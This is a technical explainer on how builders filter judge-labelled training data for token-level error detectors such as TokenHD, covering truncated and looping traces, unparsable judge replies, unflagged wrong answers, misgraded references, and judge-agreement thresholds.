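# Filtering training data for model-based error detectors

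## Corrupted and incomplete traces

An error detector is a model trained to mark mistakes in the answers of another model, called the policy model. It may score each step of an answer, each token (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) or the answer as a whole. Its training labels usually come from judges, which are language models prompted to find errors in an answer. Training brings the detector's scores closer to these labels by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far apart they are.

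Judges miss some errors, invent others and often disagree, so builders filter the labelled answers before training. TokenHD, a pipeline that trains small token-level detectors on answers marked by four judges, discards damaged answers, wrong answers in which no judge found an error, and answers on which the judges disagree. It then adds some correct solutions.

A trace is the full text of an answer, including its reasoning, and it can be corrupted or incomplete whether or not its claims are true. TokenHD removes such traces first. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) say they remove samples with "incomplete or corrupted generation traces". They do not define either adjective, report how many traces they removed, or train a detector without this filter for comparison. About 49,000 samples remained after all the filters,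 but they do not report how many they started with.

Anyone applying the rule must therefore decide what counts as damage. Four faults are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

| Fault | What is damaged | Likely result if nobody notices | Remedy that keeps the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer cut off at the token limit | The trace | A wrong answer with no false statement in it | Generate again with a higher limit |
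| Repetition loop or garbled text | The trace | Identical sentences with different labels | Leave the damaged part out of the loss |
| Judge output that a program cannot parse | The annotation | A false "no errors" | Ask the judge again |
| Quoted error that does not occur in the answer | The annotation | An error labelled as correct text | Match the quotation again |

When an annotation fails, for example because the judge's reply was malformed, the answer being judged is still usable, so it is a mistake to delete the trace rather than just the reply.

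### Cut-off answers and loops

A policy model stops generating text when it finishes its solution or reaches a token limit. In mathematics, the grader compares the final answer with a stored reference answer. A solution cut off by the limit usually has no final answer, so the grader marks it wrong even if every line is correct.

The effect of truncated answers on training depends on the detector. A detector that judges the whole answer is given text that breaks off mid-sentence and is labelled "error". With enough such examples, it can learn to predict errors from the abrupt ending and score well without checking any reasoning. The risk is greatest when the verdict comes from the last token, where the break is visible. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) trains one detector of this type. Its grader has a category for answers that contain none of the required information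 but do not contradict it, and the paper counts these answers as hallucinations. A cut-off answer would normally fall into this category. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an explicit "I don't know" as truthful and a committed answer that disagrees with the reference as hallucinated. A cut-off answer neither abstains nor commits, so it has no clear label under this definition.

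For a token-level detector, problems with unfinished solutions begin when a judge labels them. Min and colleagues ask judges whether a solution "completely and correctly solves the given problem", and then ask for the exact erroneous text. A judge can reject an unfinished solution as incomplete but have no false text to quote. It may mark nothing, which produces a wrong answer without a marked error (a separate rule deals with those). Or it may mark the last fragment, which trains the detector to score unfinished sentences as mistakes.

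The most direct look at the question comes from *LEMON*, in which Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) kept their cut-off answers. They built a detector that reads attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which an error is a claim that the supplied source does not support. For three of their six policy models, they generated new answers under a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off most of the question-answering responses, and had Qwen2.5-32B judge them. They concluded that "Truncation does not create false positives". The judge flagged too much in question answering regardless of truncation, and when a flag fell on the unfinished last sentence, the marked span was ragged.

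That is reassuring for RAGTruth but much less so for mathematics. In RAGTruth, each claim is judged against the source document, so an answer can be correct even if it is cut off. The evidence is also thin. It comes from a manual audit of 90 examples, 30 of them question answering, and no detector was trained on complete answers alone. The cut-off answers all came from models whose answers were labelled by the over-flagging judge, while human annotators labelled answers from the other three models. Because of this difference, a detector could still learn to associate abrupt endings with error labels.

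In a repetition loop, the policy model writes the same passage until it runs out of tokens. TokenHD averages its training loss over all the tokens in a sample, so if 3,000 of a trace's 4,000 tokens are in the loop, they supply three quarters of the terms. If the looped passage contains a mistake, but the judge quotes it once and the matching code marks only one copy, every other identical copy enters training labeled as correct. Garbled text asserts nothing that a judge could check, so any label on it is arbitrary.

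Repetition alone is a poor definition of corruption, though. Fang and colleagues labelled 4,355 steps from ordinary reasoning traces that the model Qwen3-8B had written on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and found that 48.8% of the steps made a point that a later step stated more fully. Removing every repetitive trace would remove most long reasoning, so a filter has to target near-verbatim repetition that continues to the token limit.

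### Judge output that cannot be read or placed

TokenHD's labels run from 0 for correct text to 1 for an error. When a judge finds no errors, the pipeline labels every token zero. A program that reads a malformed reply as an empty list of errors produces the same labels, which makes a technical failure indistinguishable from an error-free answer. Deng and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the judgments that parse, but they lose some answers as a result.

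Elsewhere in the same work, they repaired invalid replies in one of their baselines, which asks a model to state its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. If the reply contains no valid number, they ask once more with a stricter instruction. If that also fails, they use the median confidence from the validation data. Asking again would work just as well for training labels. Filling in the median lets a benchmark score every item, but it would be unsuitable for training because the label would be made up.

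A reply can also parse without error and still be misread, and a filter for unparsable output won't catch it. The judge in LEMON returned a machine-readable list of suspect spans and then discussed them in prose, sometimes withdrawing one. The parser read only the list. For a summary about *Rolling Stone*, it recorded "The magazine issued an apology" as a hallucination, even though the judge then explained that the source supported the statement. Bar-Shalom and colleagues searched the full test set and found 49 plausible retractions among 2,967 flagged spans, or 1.7%. A prompt that puts the discussion before the list would probably reduce this number.

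Quotations that do not match the answer are far more common. Min and colleagues tell judges to copy erroneous text without modification, but judges often alter the formatting of a formula or a paragraph break, and then the program cannot find the passage. To recover it they run a restoration loop:

1. A language model, o4-mini, receives the full answer and the quoted fragments, and returns the passage of the answer that best fits each one.
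2. A program checks whether each returned passage occurs verbatim in the answer. If it does, the fragment counts as restored.
3. The fragments that fail go back to o4-mini, for at most three rounds in all.

The gain was large, and very uneven across judges.

| Judge | Fragments that match at once | Gain in percentage points | Fragments that match after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.57% | 69.86 | 96.43% |
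| QwQ-32B | 44.18% | 53.28 | 97.46% |
| o4-mini | 83.19% | 15.55 | 98.74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.66% | 3.79 | 99.45% |
| Average as reported | 64.25% | 33.85 | 98.10% |

(The reported averages are not the plain means of the four rows, which would be 62.40% and 98.02%. Min and colleagues may have weighted them by the number of fragments.)

Without the loop, the labels would have been skewed toward judges that copy accurately rather than those that find errors. Dropping every fragment that did not match on the first try would have deleted more than half of QwQ-32B's marks but under 5% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 copied most accurately, but its marks scored 46.60 on token-level F1 (which combines precision and recall) on the Math-500 benchmark, compared with 55.05 for QwQ-32B and 71.39 for o4-mini.

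The program located 98.10% of the fragments in the answers. It checks only that the returned passage exists somewhere in the answer, so o4-mini could return the wrong sentence and pass. The algorithm drops the other 1.90%, and any token outside a matched fragment gets the label zero from that judge. The answer stays in the data, and an error that the judge found is now labelled as correct.

A quotation that cannot be placed can also cause the whole sample to be discarded. TokenHD weights its judges' scores, and in a stability check o4-mini received about 0.60 of the total weight. If o4-mini correctly identifies an error but its quotation cannot be placed, the other judges together can raise a token's score to at most about 0.40. TokenHD discards any sample whose highest score is below 0.5, so a formatting failure can remove a sample as if the judges had disagreed.

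Bar-Shalom and colleagues look for an exact match for each span and discard the spans they cannot find, with no restoration step. They report that all 220 flagged spans in their audit were at the right position in the answer, but the audit covers only spans that had already been matched, so the share discarded is unknown. When a judge's span cannot be found, a more careful scheme would record "unknown" for that judge on that sample, and either ask again or average over the judges whose marks could be placed.

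### What removal costs

Removing cut-off answers disproportionately removes answers to hard problems, because hard problems draw longer solutions, which hit the length limit more often. For example, a dataset might have one answer each for 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard problems. If the limit cuts off 2% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones, removing the cut-off answers leaves 4,900 easy and 3,500 hard answers, and the hard share falls from 50% to about 42%.

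The rates in that example are invented, but trace lengths do differ between tasks. In Fang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B averaged 2,294 tokens per reasoning trace on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, 5,606 on mathematics and 7,808 on competitive programming. A limit of 4,096 tokens would be well above the first average and well below the other two. Applying a single limit like this to a mixed training set would remove many of the programming and mathematics traces but keep nearly all of the factual ones.

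A 16% reduction in the amount of data probably matters little in itself. Min and colleagues trained on random subsets of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of their data and found that most of the improvement had arrived by about 50%. But removing traces by length, unlike random sampling, changes the mix of problems. It also changes the mix of attempts at hard problems by removing the long, wandering ones, many of which a detector for reasoning models will have to check in use. TokenHD may have avoided most of this because its policy model, GPT-4o-mini, writes fairly short solutions. When Min and colleagues grouped test answers by length, the top group began at 1,000 tokens.

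A builder can easily measure the effect by counting removals separately for each source and difficulty level. None of the four projects publishes such a count.

### Repairing a trace instead of removing it

The builder can repair a cut-off answer by generating it again with a higher length limit. If the builder instead keeps the old limit and resamples until an answer fits, every problem stays in the data but only shorter attempts are kept, so the data is still biased against long reasoning. A higher limit takes more computation and doesn't fix an answer stuck in a loop, because the repetition will continue until it reaches the new limit too.

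Masking keeps the trace in the input but excludes the damaged part from the training loss. It suits detectors that score tokens or steps, because the undamaged part still has valid labels. In the example above, masking only the unfinished last sentence would keep the hard share at 50%. Masking can't fix a single label for the whole answer that is wrong because the answer never ended, since one label can't be partly masked.

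Evidence on excluding overlong outputs comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy model trains on rewards for its own answers. Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *DAPO* that penalising cut-off answers punishes sound reasoning just for being long. When they masked the loss on those answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. The same mislabelling occurs in detector training, but this result measures problem solving, so it doesn't show how much a detector would gain.

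Another option is to cut the trace after its first error. The Qwen team did this in their 2025 work on process reward models, which score a solution step by step, on the ground that the validity of later steps no longer matters. This also makes many cut-off solutions usable. If a solution goes wrong at step 6 and hits the limit at step 20, trimming leaves a sound six-step example. Trimming does not help with cut-off solutions that contain no error. It also discards any later, independent mistakes, which is acceptable for a detector that looks for the first error but not for one like TokenHD, whose judges must list them all. A smaller risk is that every trimmed solution ends at its error, so a detector that reads the whole answer at once, rather than from left to right, could use the end of the text to locate the error.

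REDE, the method of Fang and colleagues, removes steps from intact traces, both in training and when the detector is in use. They assume that most steps in a long trace give a detector no information about whether the final answer is right. Of the steps they labelled on AIME 2024, 73.0% were repetitive or irrelevant. To find such steps without human labels, they measure the attention from the last token of the final answer to each step, then take the highest-scoring steps as examples of informative steps and the lowest-scoring as examples of noisy ones. They then train a small network to map informative steps close together and scatter the noisy ones. For a new trace, they compute how far each step lies from its neighbours on that map and delete the most distant steps.

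They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, as a percentage. Across two policy models and four datasets, trimming improved a detector trained with correctness labels by 4.4 to 8.7 points. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC rose from 80.42 to 86.44. Deleting steps at random lowered it to 74.57, so the gain depends on which steps are removed, not on shorter text alone. Performance peaked when about 70% of the steps were removed. One existing selection method reached 87.31 with the same detector, so REDE was not the best selector in every case.

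None of this repairs a damaged trace. REDE learns from the attention of a final answer, which a cut-off trace doesn't have. Its detectors also produce one label for the whole answer. Deleting steps is dangerous for a detector that must locate the mistake, because a false start that the model later abandons may look irrelevant to the final answer but still be the text the detector should mark.

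## Wrong answers in which no judge found an error

A trace can be intact and still receive two verdicts that clash: the grader marks the final answer wrong, while every judge reads the solution and marks nothing. Min and colleagues discard these unflagged wrong answers after removing the damaged traces. They do not report how many they removed. (Their rule on low agreement would have caught the same answers, because an answer without marks scores 0 throughout, below the 0.5 threshold.)

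### The argument for removal

The reasoning behind the rule has four steps:

1. A solution with a wrong final answer contains an error somewhere.
2. When no judge marks anything, every token gets the label "correct".
3. At least some of those labels are therefore false.
4. Training on them teaches the detector to pass errors.

Few of the labels are false, but those few fall on exactly the text that the detector is supposed to find, which is scarce in the training data. In a 500-token answer with a 20-token mistake, for example, 480 labels are right and the 20 on the mistake are wrong. A detector that gives one verdict for the whole answer can take its label from the grade, so the rule matters only for detectors that locate errors.

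How much harm the false labels do depends on the training loss. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, a token labelled 0 with predicted error score s adds −log(1 − s) to the loss. That term shrinks as s approaches 0, so training pushes down the scores on the missed mistake. Min and colleagues prefer a weighted loss. Let a be a token's label and q the share of the answer's tokens whose labels are at or below a threshold. Then each token contributes

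−[q · a · log s + (1 − q) · (1 − a) · log(1 − s)].

In an answer without marks, every a is 0 and q is 1, so both terms are zero. As written, the formula makes an unflagged wrong answer harmless, because the answer has no effect on training. Clean solutions, which have a correct final answer and no marked error, would have no effect either, yet Min and colleagues add some on purpose. Their code may therefore compute the weights over a batch or the whole dataset, in which case the false labels do affect training.

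### When a wrong grade does not mean a faulty solution

The first step of the argument is the weakest. These invented cases show how it can fail.

| Case | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | The solver correctly gets 42, but the stored answer is 24 | No error |
| Grader rejects an equivalent form | The solver writes 0 < x < 1, and the stored answer is (0, 1) | No error |
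| Ambiguous question | "20% off, then a further 10%": the solver takes the 10% from the reduced price, the reference from the original price | None that is defensible |
| Omission | Asked for all solutions of x² = 9, the solver shows that 3 works and stops | An error, but no false sentence before the final answer |

When the reference answer is wrong or the grader is too strict, the solution may be flawless. The all-clear label is then correct, and the rule discards a useful example of a correct solution. This loss usually matters little, because correct solutions are easy to collect. Removal is most justified for ambiguous questions, since neither label is right.

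An omission is a real error, but the label format cannot express it well because, as with a cut-off answer, the judge finds nothing false to quote in the reasoning. The judge could always quote the final answer, which is wrong by definition. That would preserve the first step of the argument, but it would train the detector to mark where the failure became visible rather than where the reasoning fell short.

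### How many of the discarded answers are really wrong

Take an illustrative batch of 1,000 answers graded wrong. Suppose that 30 of them are misgraded and that judges flag 2% of sound solutions, which leaves about 29 misgraded answers unflagged. If the judges miss 30% of real errors, they also leave 291 of the 970 faulty answers unflagged, so about 91% of the unflagged group contains a real error. If they miss only 5%, the number of unflagged faulty answers falls to about 49, and the share falls to about 62%. In general, with g the misgraded share, m the share of faulty answers that judges miss and f the share of sound solutions that they flag, the share with a real error is

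(1 − g)m / [(1 − g)m + g(1 − f)].

The better the judges, the more the rule removes bad references and grading mistakes instead of missed errors.

With several judges, m is the chance that all of them miss an error. Four independent judges that each miss 30% of errors would all miss the same error 0.8% of the time, and about 21% of the unflagged group would then contain a real error. But real judges tend to miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader and judge errors, cites a finding that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes. Two independent judges would both miss 9% of errors, and about 75% of the unflagged group would then contain a real error.

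The 3% misgrading rate in this example is probably too low. *KisMATH* (2025) compared OpenAI o3's answers with the reference answers for 1,000 random problems from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The disagreements revealed 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions. This check would have missed any wrong reference answer that o3 also gave. GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of the full test set that, according to *SWI* (2025), fixes the mislabelled items and drops badly worded questions.

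Errors in about 2% of problems matter because the rule acts only on answers graded wrong, and the share of those that are misgraded grows as the policy model improves. If 1.1% of references are wrong and a model correctly solves 95% of the problems, about 17% of the answers graded wrong are actually correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) introduced cleaned "platinum" versions of fifteen benchmarks and attributed more than half of model failures to label noise on most of the benchmarks studied. Strong models had nearly solved these benchmarks, so the figure is near the top of the range.

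Graders that reject correct answers are an even larger problem. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four answers per problem for Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and graded them with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program. It rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Xu and colleagues then asked two language models to check each rejected answer against the reference, and counted a rejection as mistaken only if both models found the answer correct. By that standard, 87,000 rejections, or 38.5%, were mistaken. They checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause was natural language in either the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting, such as missing spaces, and in notation, such as intervals instead of inequalities. Because the two models compared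 answers with the stored reference, this count mostly leaves out correct answers that were rejected because the reference was wrong.

Some of TokenHD's training problems also come from Big-Math. TokenHD uses a different policy model, so the 38.5% figure may not apply to it, but it is a reason to be cautious about Big-Math problems.

Other measurements look milder because they use a different base. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers and almost never accept a wrong one. For a policy model that truly solves 60% of its problems, those rates imply that 10% to 17% of rejected answers are correct. For one that solves 90%, they imply 39% to 56%. The graders do much worse outside mathematics. The survey reports that they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based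 grader accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, with lists and free text among the worst cases. The problem persists in current work. The grading rule for the MATH benchmark in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) cleans up formulas and compares plain numbers, but it does not recognise every equivalent form.

The formula gives a different result with measured rates. The 16.4% below comes from a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which found that this share of the "wrong" answers it collected from a model were right.

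| Share of "wrong" answers that are misgraded | Unflagged answers with a real error, if judges miss 30% | If judges miss 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (invented) | 91% | 62% |
| 16.4% | 61% | 21% |
| 38.5% | 33% | 8% |

With a crude grader and good judges, more than nine in ten of the all-clear labels would be true. The argument for removal then mostly fails, although removal still does little damage. It is better to repair the grader first, because that returns the correct solutions to the clean group and leaves a smaller set in which the first step of the argument holds.

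### The judges' blind spots

The main objection to the rule is that it excludes some answers that really are wrong. Every judge missed the mistakes in these answers, so they are examples of the errors that judges cannot detect. A detector that never trains on them is likely to miss such errors too. This matters most for a detector meant to catch errors that a prompted judge would miss.

Judges often miss the errors in wrong answers. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model used as a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In another, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak policy model but only 17% from a strong one. So the discarded group should grow as policy models improve, and convincing mistakes should make up more of it.

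Keeping these answers labeled as error-free would be worse than removing them, because the detector would learn to accept the mistakes that judges miss, whereas removal only leaves it without examples of those mistakes. The objection is a reason to try to find better labels for these answers.

Removal also gives less protection than it appears to. If a solution contains two independent mistakes and the judges find only one, the answer stays in the data and the other mistake enters training labelled as correct. Marking the wrong text has a similar effect. *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports a test in which a model checked 198 answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model accepted 54 of the 129 wrong answers and rejected 75, but it identified the actual error in only 19 of those 75. If such a judge labelled training data, the rule would discard the 54 and keep the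 75, most of them with the wrong text marked.

Nobody appears to have tested the objection directly, by training the same detector with and without unflagged wrong answers. Min and colleagues varied the judge weighting, the loss and the amount of data, but not this filter. They do have most of what a test would need. GPT-5 and o3 labelled their benchmark answers, and the four training judges annotated the same answers, so they could count how many errors the detector finds among those that GPT-5 or o3 marked and all four judges missed. (Wrong answers in which GPT-5 and o3 found nothing either are missing from their tests as well.)

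Their published results are only indirect evidence. TokenHD-8B, a detector with about eight billion parameters, scored 64.55 on Math-500, ahead of three of its four judges, so a detector can outperform individual judges it learned from. It may have done so by learning from errors that different judges caught, in which case the score would not show whether it can detect errors that all of them missed. On answers written by Gemini-2.0-Flash, the score fell to 41.42. Min and colleagues then added training data that included Gemini's own mathematics answers, and the score rose only to 42.47. The judges may have missed Gemini's subtler mistakes, causing the filters to remove the answers that contained them. Poor labels on the remaining answers could also explain the small gain.

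Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide closer evidence in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, which uses the opposite rule. They define a reasoning hallucination as a coherent, persuasive chain of reasoning that contains a hidden error. To build a test set called ReTruthQA, they collected long reasoning traces from two DeepSeek-R1 models and used GPT-4o-mini to drop wrong answers whose reasoning was plainly flawed. Two human readers then had three to eight minutes per trace, depending on the subject, to find an error. If the readers found none but the answer was wrong, the trace stayed in the data, labelled "hallucinated".

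They can keep these traces because they need only one label for the whole trace, whereas TokenHD needs to know which tokens are wrong. Misgrading can make their labels wrong too, because a sound trace with a misgraded answer would pass the human readers and then count as a hallucination. For their main detection test, they kept one truthful and one hallucinated trace per question. This gives some protection against wrong references, since a question with a wrong reference would rarely have any trace graded correct.

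On the mathematics part, with traces from the 7B model, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached an AUROC of 55.6, where 50 is chance. Its builders used consensus filtering, which keeps an answer only if two labelling methods agree about it. This also removes wrong answers in which no judge found an error. A related model trained on human step labels reached 66.0, and GPT-4o, simply prompted to judge, reached 75.1. This pattern would be expected if filtering had left a blind spot. But neither reward model was built for long reasoning traces, the mathematics part has only 57 questions, and the two reward models differ in more than the filter. GPT-4o's score also shows that a model judge can often detect errors that a hurried human reader misses.

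### Finding the error after all

The alternative to removal that takes the least work is to judge the answer again with the reference answer in view. A judge given the correct result can work backwards to the line where the solution goes wrong. But a judge told that an answer is wrong may invent a mistake, and if the answer was misgraded, any mistake it names is invented. The judge should therefore first check whether the two answers are equivalent, as in Xu and colleagues' check, and search for an error only if they are not. The prompt should also explicitly allow the judge to reply that the reference itself looks wrong. Xu and colleagues' hand check supports the equivalence stage, but it does not show how well judges locate an error once they have seen the reference.

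Human review can settle the remaining cases, and it is more efficient to review by problem than by answer. If several attempts agree with each other but not with the reference answer, the reference may be wrong, and correcting it fixes the grading of every answer to that problem. Statistical screening can decide what people look at first. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* compares screening methods on GSM8K and finds that each one catches many invalid questions early and then levels off. Different methods catch different questions, and none found them all. Reviewers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on solution steps, are wrong.

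Monte Carlo labelling needs no judge, so in principle it can find errors that judges miss. The builder cuts the solution after a given step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the completions reach the reference answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues drew 16 completions per cut and looked for the step from which more than 90% (at least 15) failed. They searched by repeatedly halving the solution, which takes about five cuts, or 80 completions, for a 20-step solution.

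The method measures how likely the model is to recover, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the step is correct. If a capable model repairs a mistake in most completions, the faulty step looks correct. If the problem is so hard that nearly every attempt fails, the search marks the first step as the error. A wrong reference answer has the same effect, since no correct completion can match it. Running completions from the bare question before the search would expose the last two cases. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes a way to adjust the labels for a model's self-correction. For every generator model tested, the adjusted labels agreed with human step labels better than plain Monte Carlo labels did.

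### Keeping only a label for the whole answer

A builder can also label the whole answer as wrong without locating the error. The detector must then learn to identify the faulty steps from that label alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains step-level detectors this way with a method called LCA. LCA uses multiple-instance learning, a technique for data in which groups of items, called bags, are labeled instead of individual items. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive.

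Here the bag is a solution, and its items are the solution's beginnings: step 1, steps 1 to 2, and so on up to the full text. The detector gives each beginning a probability p_t that it contains an error. Once an error has occurred, every longer beginning contains it too, so the true label of the whole solution is the highest label of any beginning. To train on whole-answer labels, LCA pools the step scores into a single prediction P:

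P = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

High-scoring steps get more weight, and the temperature α controls how much more. The loss is −log P if the final answer is wrong and −log(1 − P) if it is right.

To see why α matters, suppose only the last of four steps is wrong and a perfect detector outputs 0, 0, 0, 1.

| Pooling | P for the perfect detector |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 |
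| α = 1 | 0.48 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Maximum | 1 |

With α = 1, the loss still treats the perfect output as half wrong, and the detector can reduce the loss only by raising its scores on correct steps. The maximum failed when Jia and colleagues tried it, although it looks ideal by comparison. The last beginning the detector scores is the complete solution, so it can satisfy the loss by judging only that one. Its scores stayed near zero until the final step, and its ability to locate errors improved and then collapsed. Their pooling gives every step some weight, which discourages this shortcut.

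They also prove that, when α is small enough, only the true step labels minimise the expected loss. The proof assumes that correct beginnings do not appear overwhelmingly in wrong solutions. In their main experiments they used α = 1 because it scored best on one part of the benchmark, so the guarantee may not cover the detector they report.

The training data was Math-Shepherd, a set of 445,000 solutions whose Monte Carlo step labels were discarded. The test set was ProcessBench, about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions, where the detector must identify that step, with accuracy on correct ones. Both detectors below start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

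| Part of ProcessBench | Trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels | LCA, whole-answer labels only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| MATH | 31.1 | 48.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7 | 26.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 8.1 | 19.9 |
| Average | 27.8 | 40.2 |

The MATH score is slightly inflated because Jia and colleagues chose α on that part. The strongest rival method averaged 38.1 and beat LCA on the two hardest parts. On Omni-MATH, LCA located the error in only 11.3% of faulty solutions. Still, the comparison shows that a wrong answer with no marked error can be used for training, and that a correct label for the whole answer can be more useful than noisy labels for every step.

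LCA outperformed labels that came from Monte Carlo estimates, not from judges, so its result does not show that keeping unflagged wrong answers is better than discarding them. LCA also has no protection against correct answers being graded as wrong. Such an answer enters training as "contains an error", and the detector has to mark one of its steps as the error. When Jia and colleagues tested label noise, they added faulty solutions to the correct group and left the answers labelled wrong unchanged, so they did not test this kind of misgrading.

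A cruder method did better on the same benchmark. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step wrong if the final answer is wrong and every step right otherwise. To absorb the resulting noise, the detector splits its prediction for each step among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer". During training, the buffer's share is counted at random toward whichever label the step has, so the detector can put doubtful steps there with little penalty. The last step gets no buffer and extra weight, because it follows the final grade most closely. Starting from the same 7B model and the same Math-Shepherd solutions, FreePRM averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench, against 28.9 for a detector trained on the step labels. But the result looks unstable, since the average was 49.1 with 20% of the data and only 41.7 with 40%. This makes it hard to rank FreePRM against LCA from separate experiments.

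TokenHD could in principle combine the two kinds of training, with token labels where the judges found an error and a pooled loss for the unflagged wrong answers. But Jia and colleagues' solutions seldom have more than a few dozen steps, so their results don't show whether the pooling works for bags of hundreds or thousands of tokens. For a perfect detector and a 1,000-token answer with a 20-token error, P is only 0.05 at α = 1, because the 980 correct tokens outweigh the rest. P rises to 0.75 at α = 0.2 and to almost 1 at α = 0.1, but lowering α brings the pooling closer to the maximum, and the detector could then flag only the last token, which, like the last step, comes after everything it needs to classify the answer. Pooling over sentences would keep the bags small but locate the errors in these answers less precisely.

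## What it means for judges to agree, and the rules built on it

When judges mark errors in an answer, their marks often conflict, and the builder has to decide how much agreement makes the labels usable. "Agreement" can mean several things. Suppose two judges read an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer, and one marks step 3 while the other marks step 6. They agree that there is an error but not where it is. If the first judge reads the solution again and marks step 5, it also disagrees with itself. Monte Carlo labelling might pick step 6, in agreement with the second judge.

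| Kind of agreement | Filter built on it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| That an error exists | Keep the answer if the yes-or-no verdicts match | Keep |
| On where the error is | Keep it if the marks fall on the same step or the same words | Discard |
| Among repeated runs of one judge | Keep it if enough runs mark the same place | Discard |
| Between labelling methods | Keep it if, say, a judge and Monte Carlo labelling mark the same step | Depends on which judge the builder uses |

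A filter can combine these. For example, a builder who runs one judge five times can compare the five verdicts or the five locations.

Two judges are much less likely to agree by chance on the location of an error than on the verdict that there is one. If each judge marks one of the eight steps at random, they always agree that there is an error, but they agree on its location only one time in eight. Agreement on the location is therefore better evidence that the mark is right than agreement on the verdict alone.

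*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares two ways of filtering training data for a detector that writes out a check of each step before giving its verdict. A language model wrote the checks used for training. One filter kept a check if its verdicts on the steps matched step labels that the researchers treated as correct, which left 65,000 examples. The other ignored the steps and kept a check if its last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, which left 128,000. The smaller set produced a substantially better detector, as measured by how well it guided another model's search for solutions. Requiring agreement on location therefore helped more than having twice as much data. But this was agreement with trusted labels, and two fallible judges can agree on a location and both be wrong.

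### TokenHD's 0.5 rule

TokenHD combines agreement among judges, among repeated runs and on location into one number. Min and colleagues run each judge several times on an answer. For token i, let r_ik be the share of judge k's runs that mark the token, and let w_k be the judge's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The token's score is

s_i = Σ_k w_k r_ik.

Min and colleagues remove a sample for "low annotation consistency" if its highest token score is below 0.5.

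The effect of this rule depends on the weights. Min and colleagues fitted them on a small held-out set, choosing the values that brought the combined scores closest to labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. The weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which leaves about 0.01 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B. All four judges date from 2025.

With these weights, o4-mini can keep a sample by itself, but the other three judges together cannot. The table shows the outcome of some cases if each judge runs once.

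| Marks on the answer | Highest score, equal weights | Highest score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges mark four different spans | 0.25, discard | 0.60, keep |
| Only o4-mini marks anything | 0.25, discard | 0.60, keep |
| The other three mark the same words, o4-mini marks nothing | 0.75, keep | 0.40, discard |
| GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B mark the same words, the others nothing | 0.50, keep | 0.39, discard |

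In the first row, all four judges found the answer wrong, but the equal-weight rule discards the sample as inconsistent because it measures agreement on the error's location and ignores agreement that an error exists. Learned weights keep the sample, but only because o4-mini's mark is enough on its own. In the third row, three of the four judges agree on the exact words, so equal weights keep the sample, but learned weights discard it.

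So with a single run per judge, the rule reduces to "keep the answer if o4-mini marked something", which is hardly a test of agreement. This does not depend on the exact weights. Min and colleagues refitted them on 1,000 resamples of each of two held-out sets, and the 95% intervals for o4-mini's weight went no lower than 0.52. Nor does it depend on the exact threshold, since any value between 0.40 and 0.60 would have the same effect. (They did test other thresholds for scoring their detectors, but not for the filter.)

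Repeated runs make the rule stricter, because o4-mini contributes its full 0.60 only if it marks the same token every time. When the other judges give a token less support, o4-mini must mark it in more of its runs.

| Other judges that mark the token in all their runs | Share of o4-mini's runs that must mark it |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| QwQ-32B | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| All three | 17% |

In practice, the rule mostly measures whether o4-mini gives the same judgment repeatedly, with some allowance for support from GPT-4.1. This exposes random mistakes, but a mistake that o4-mini makes every time passes the filter even without support from GPT-4.1.

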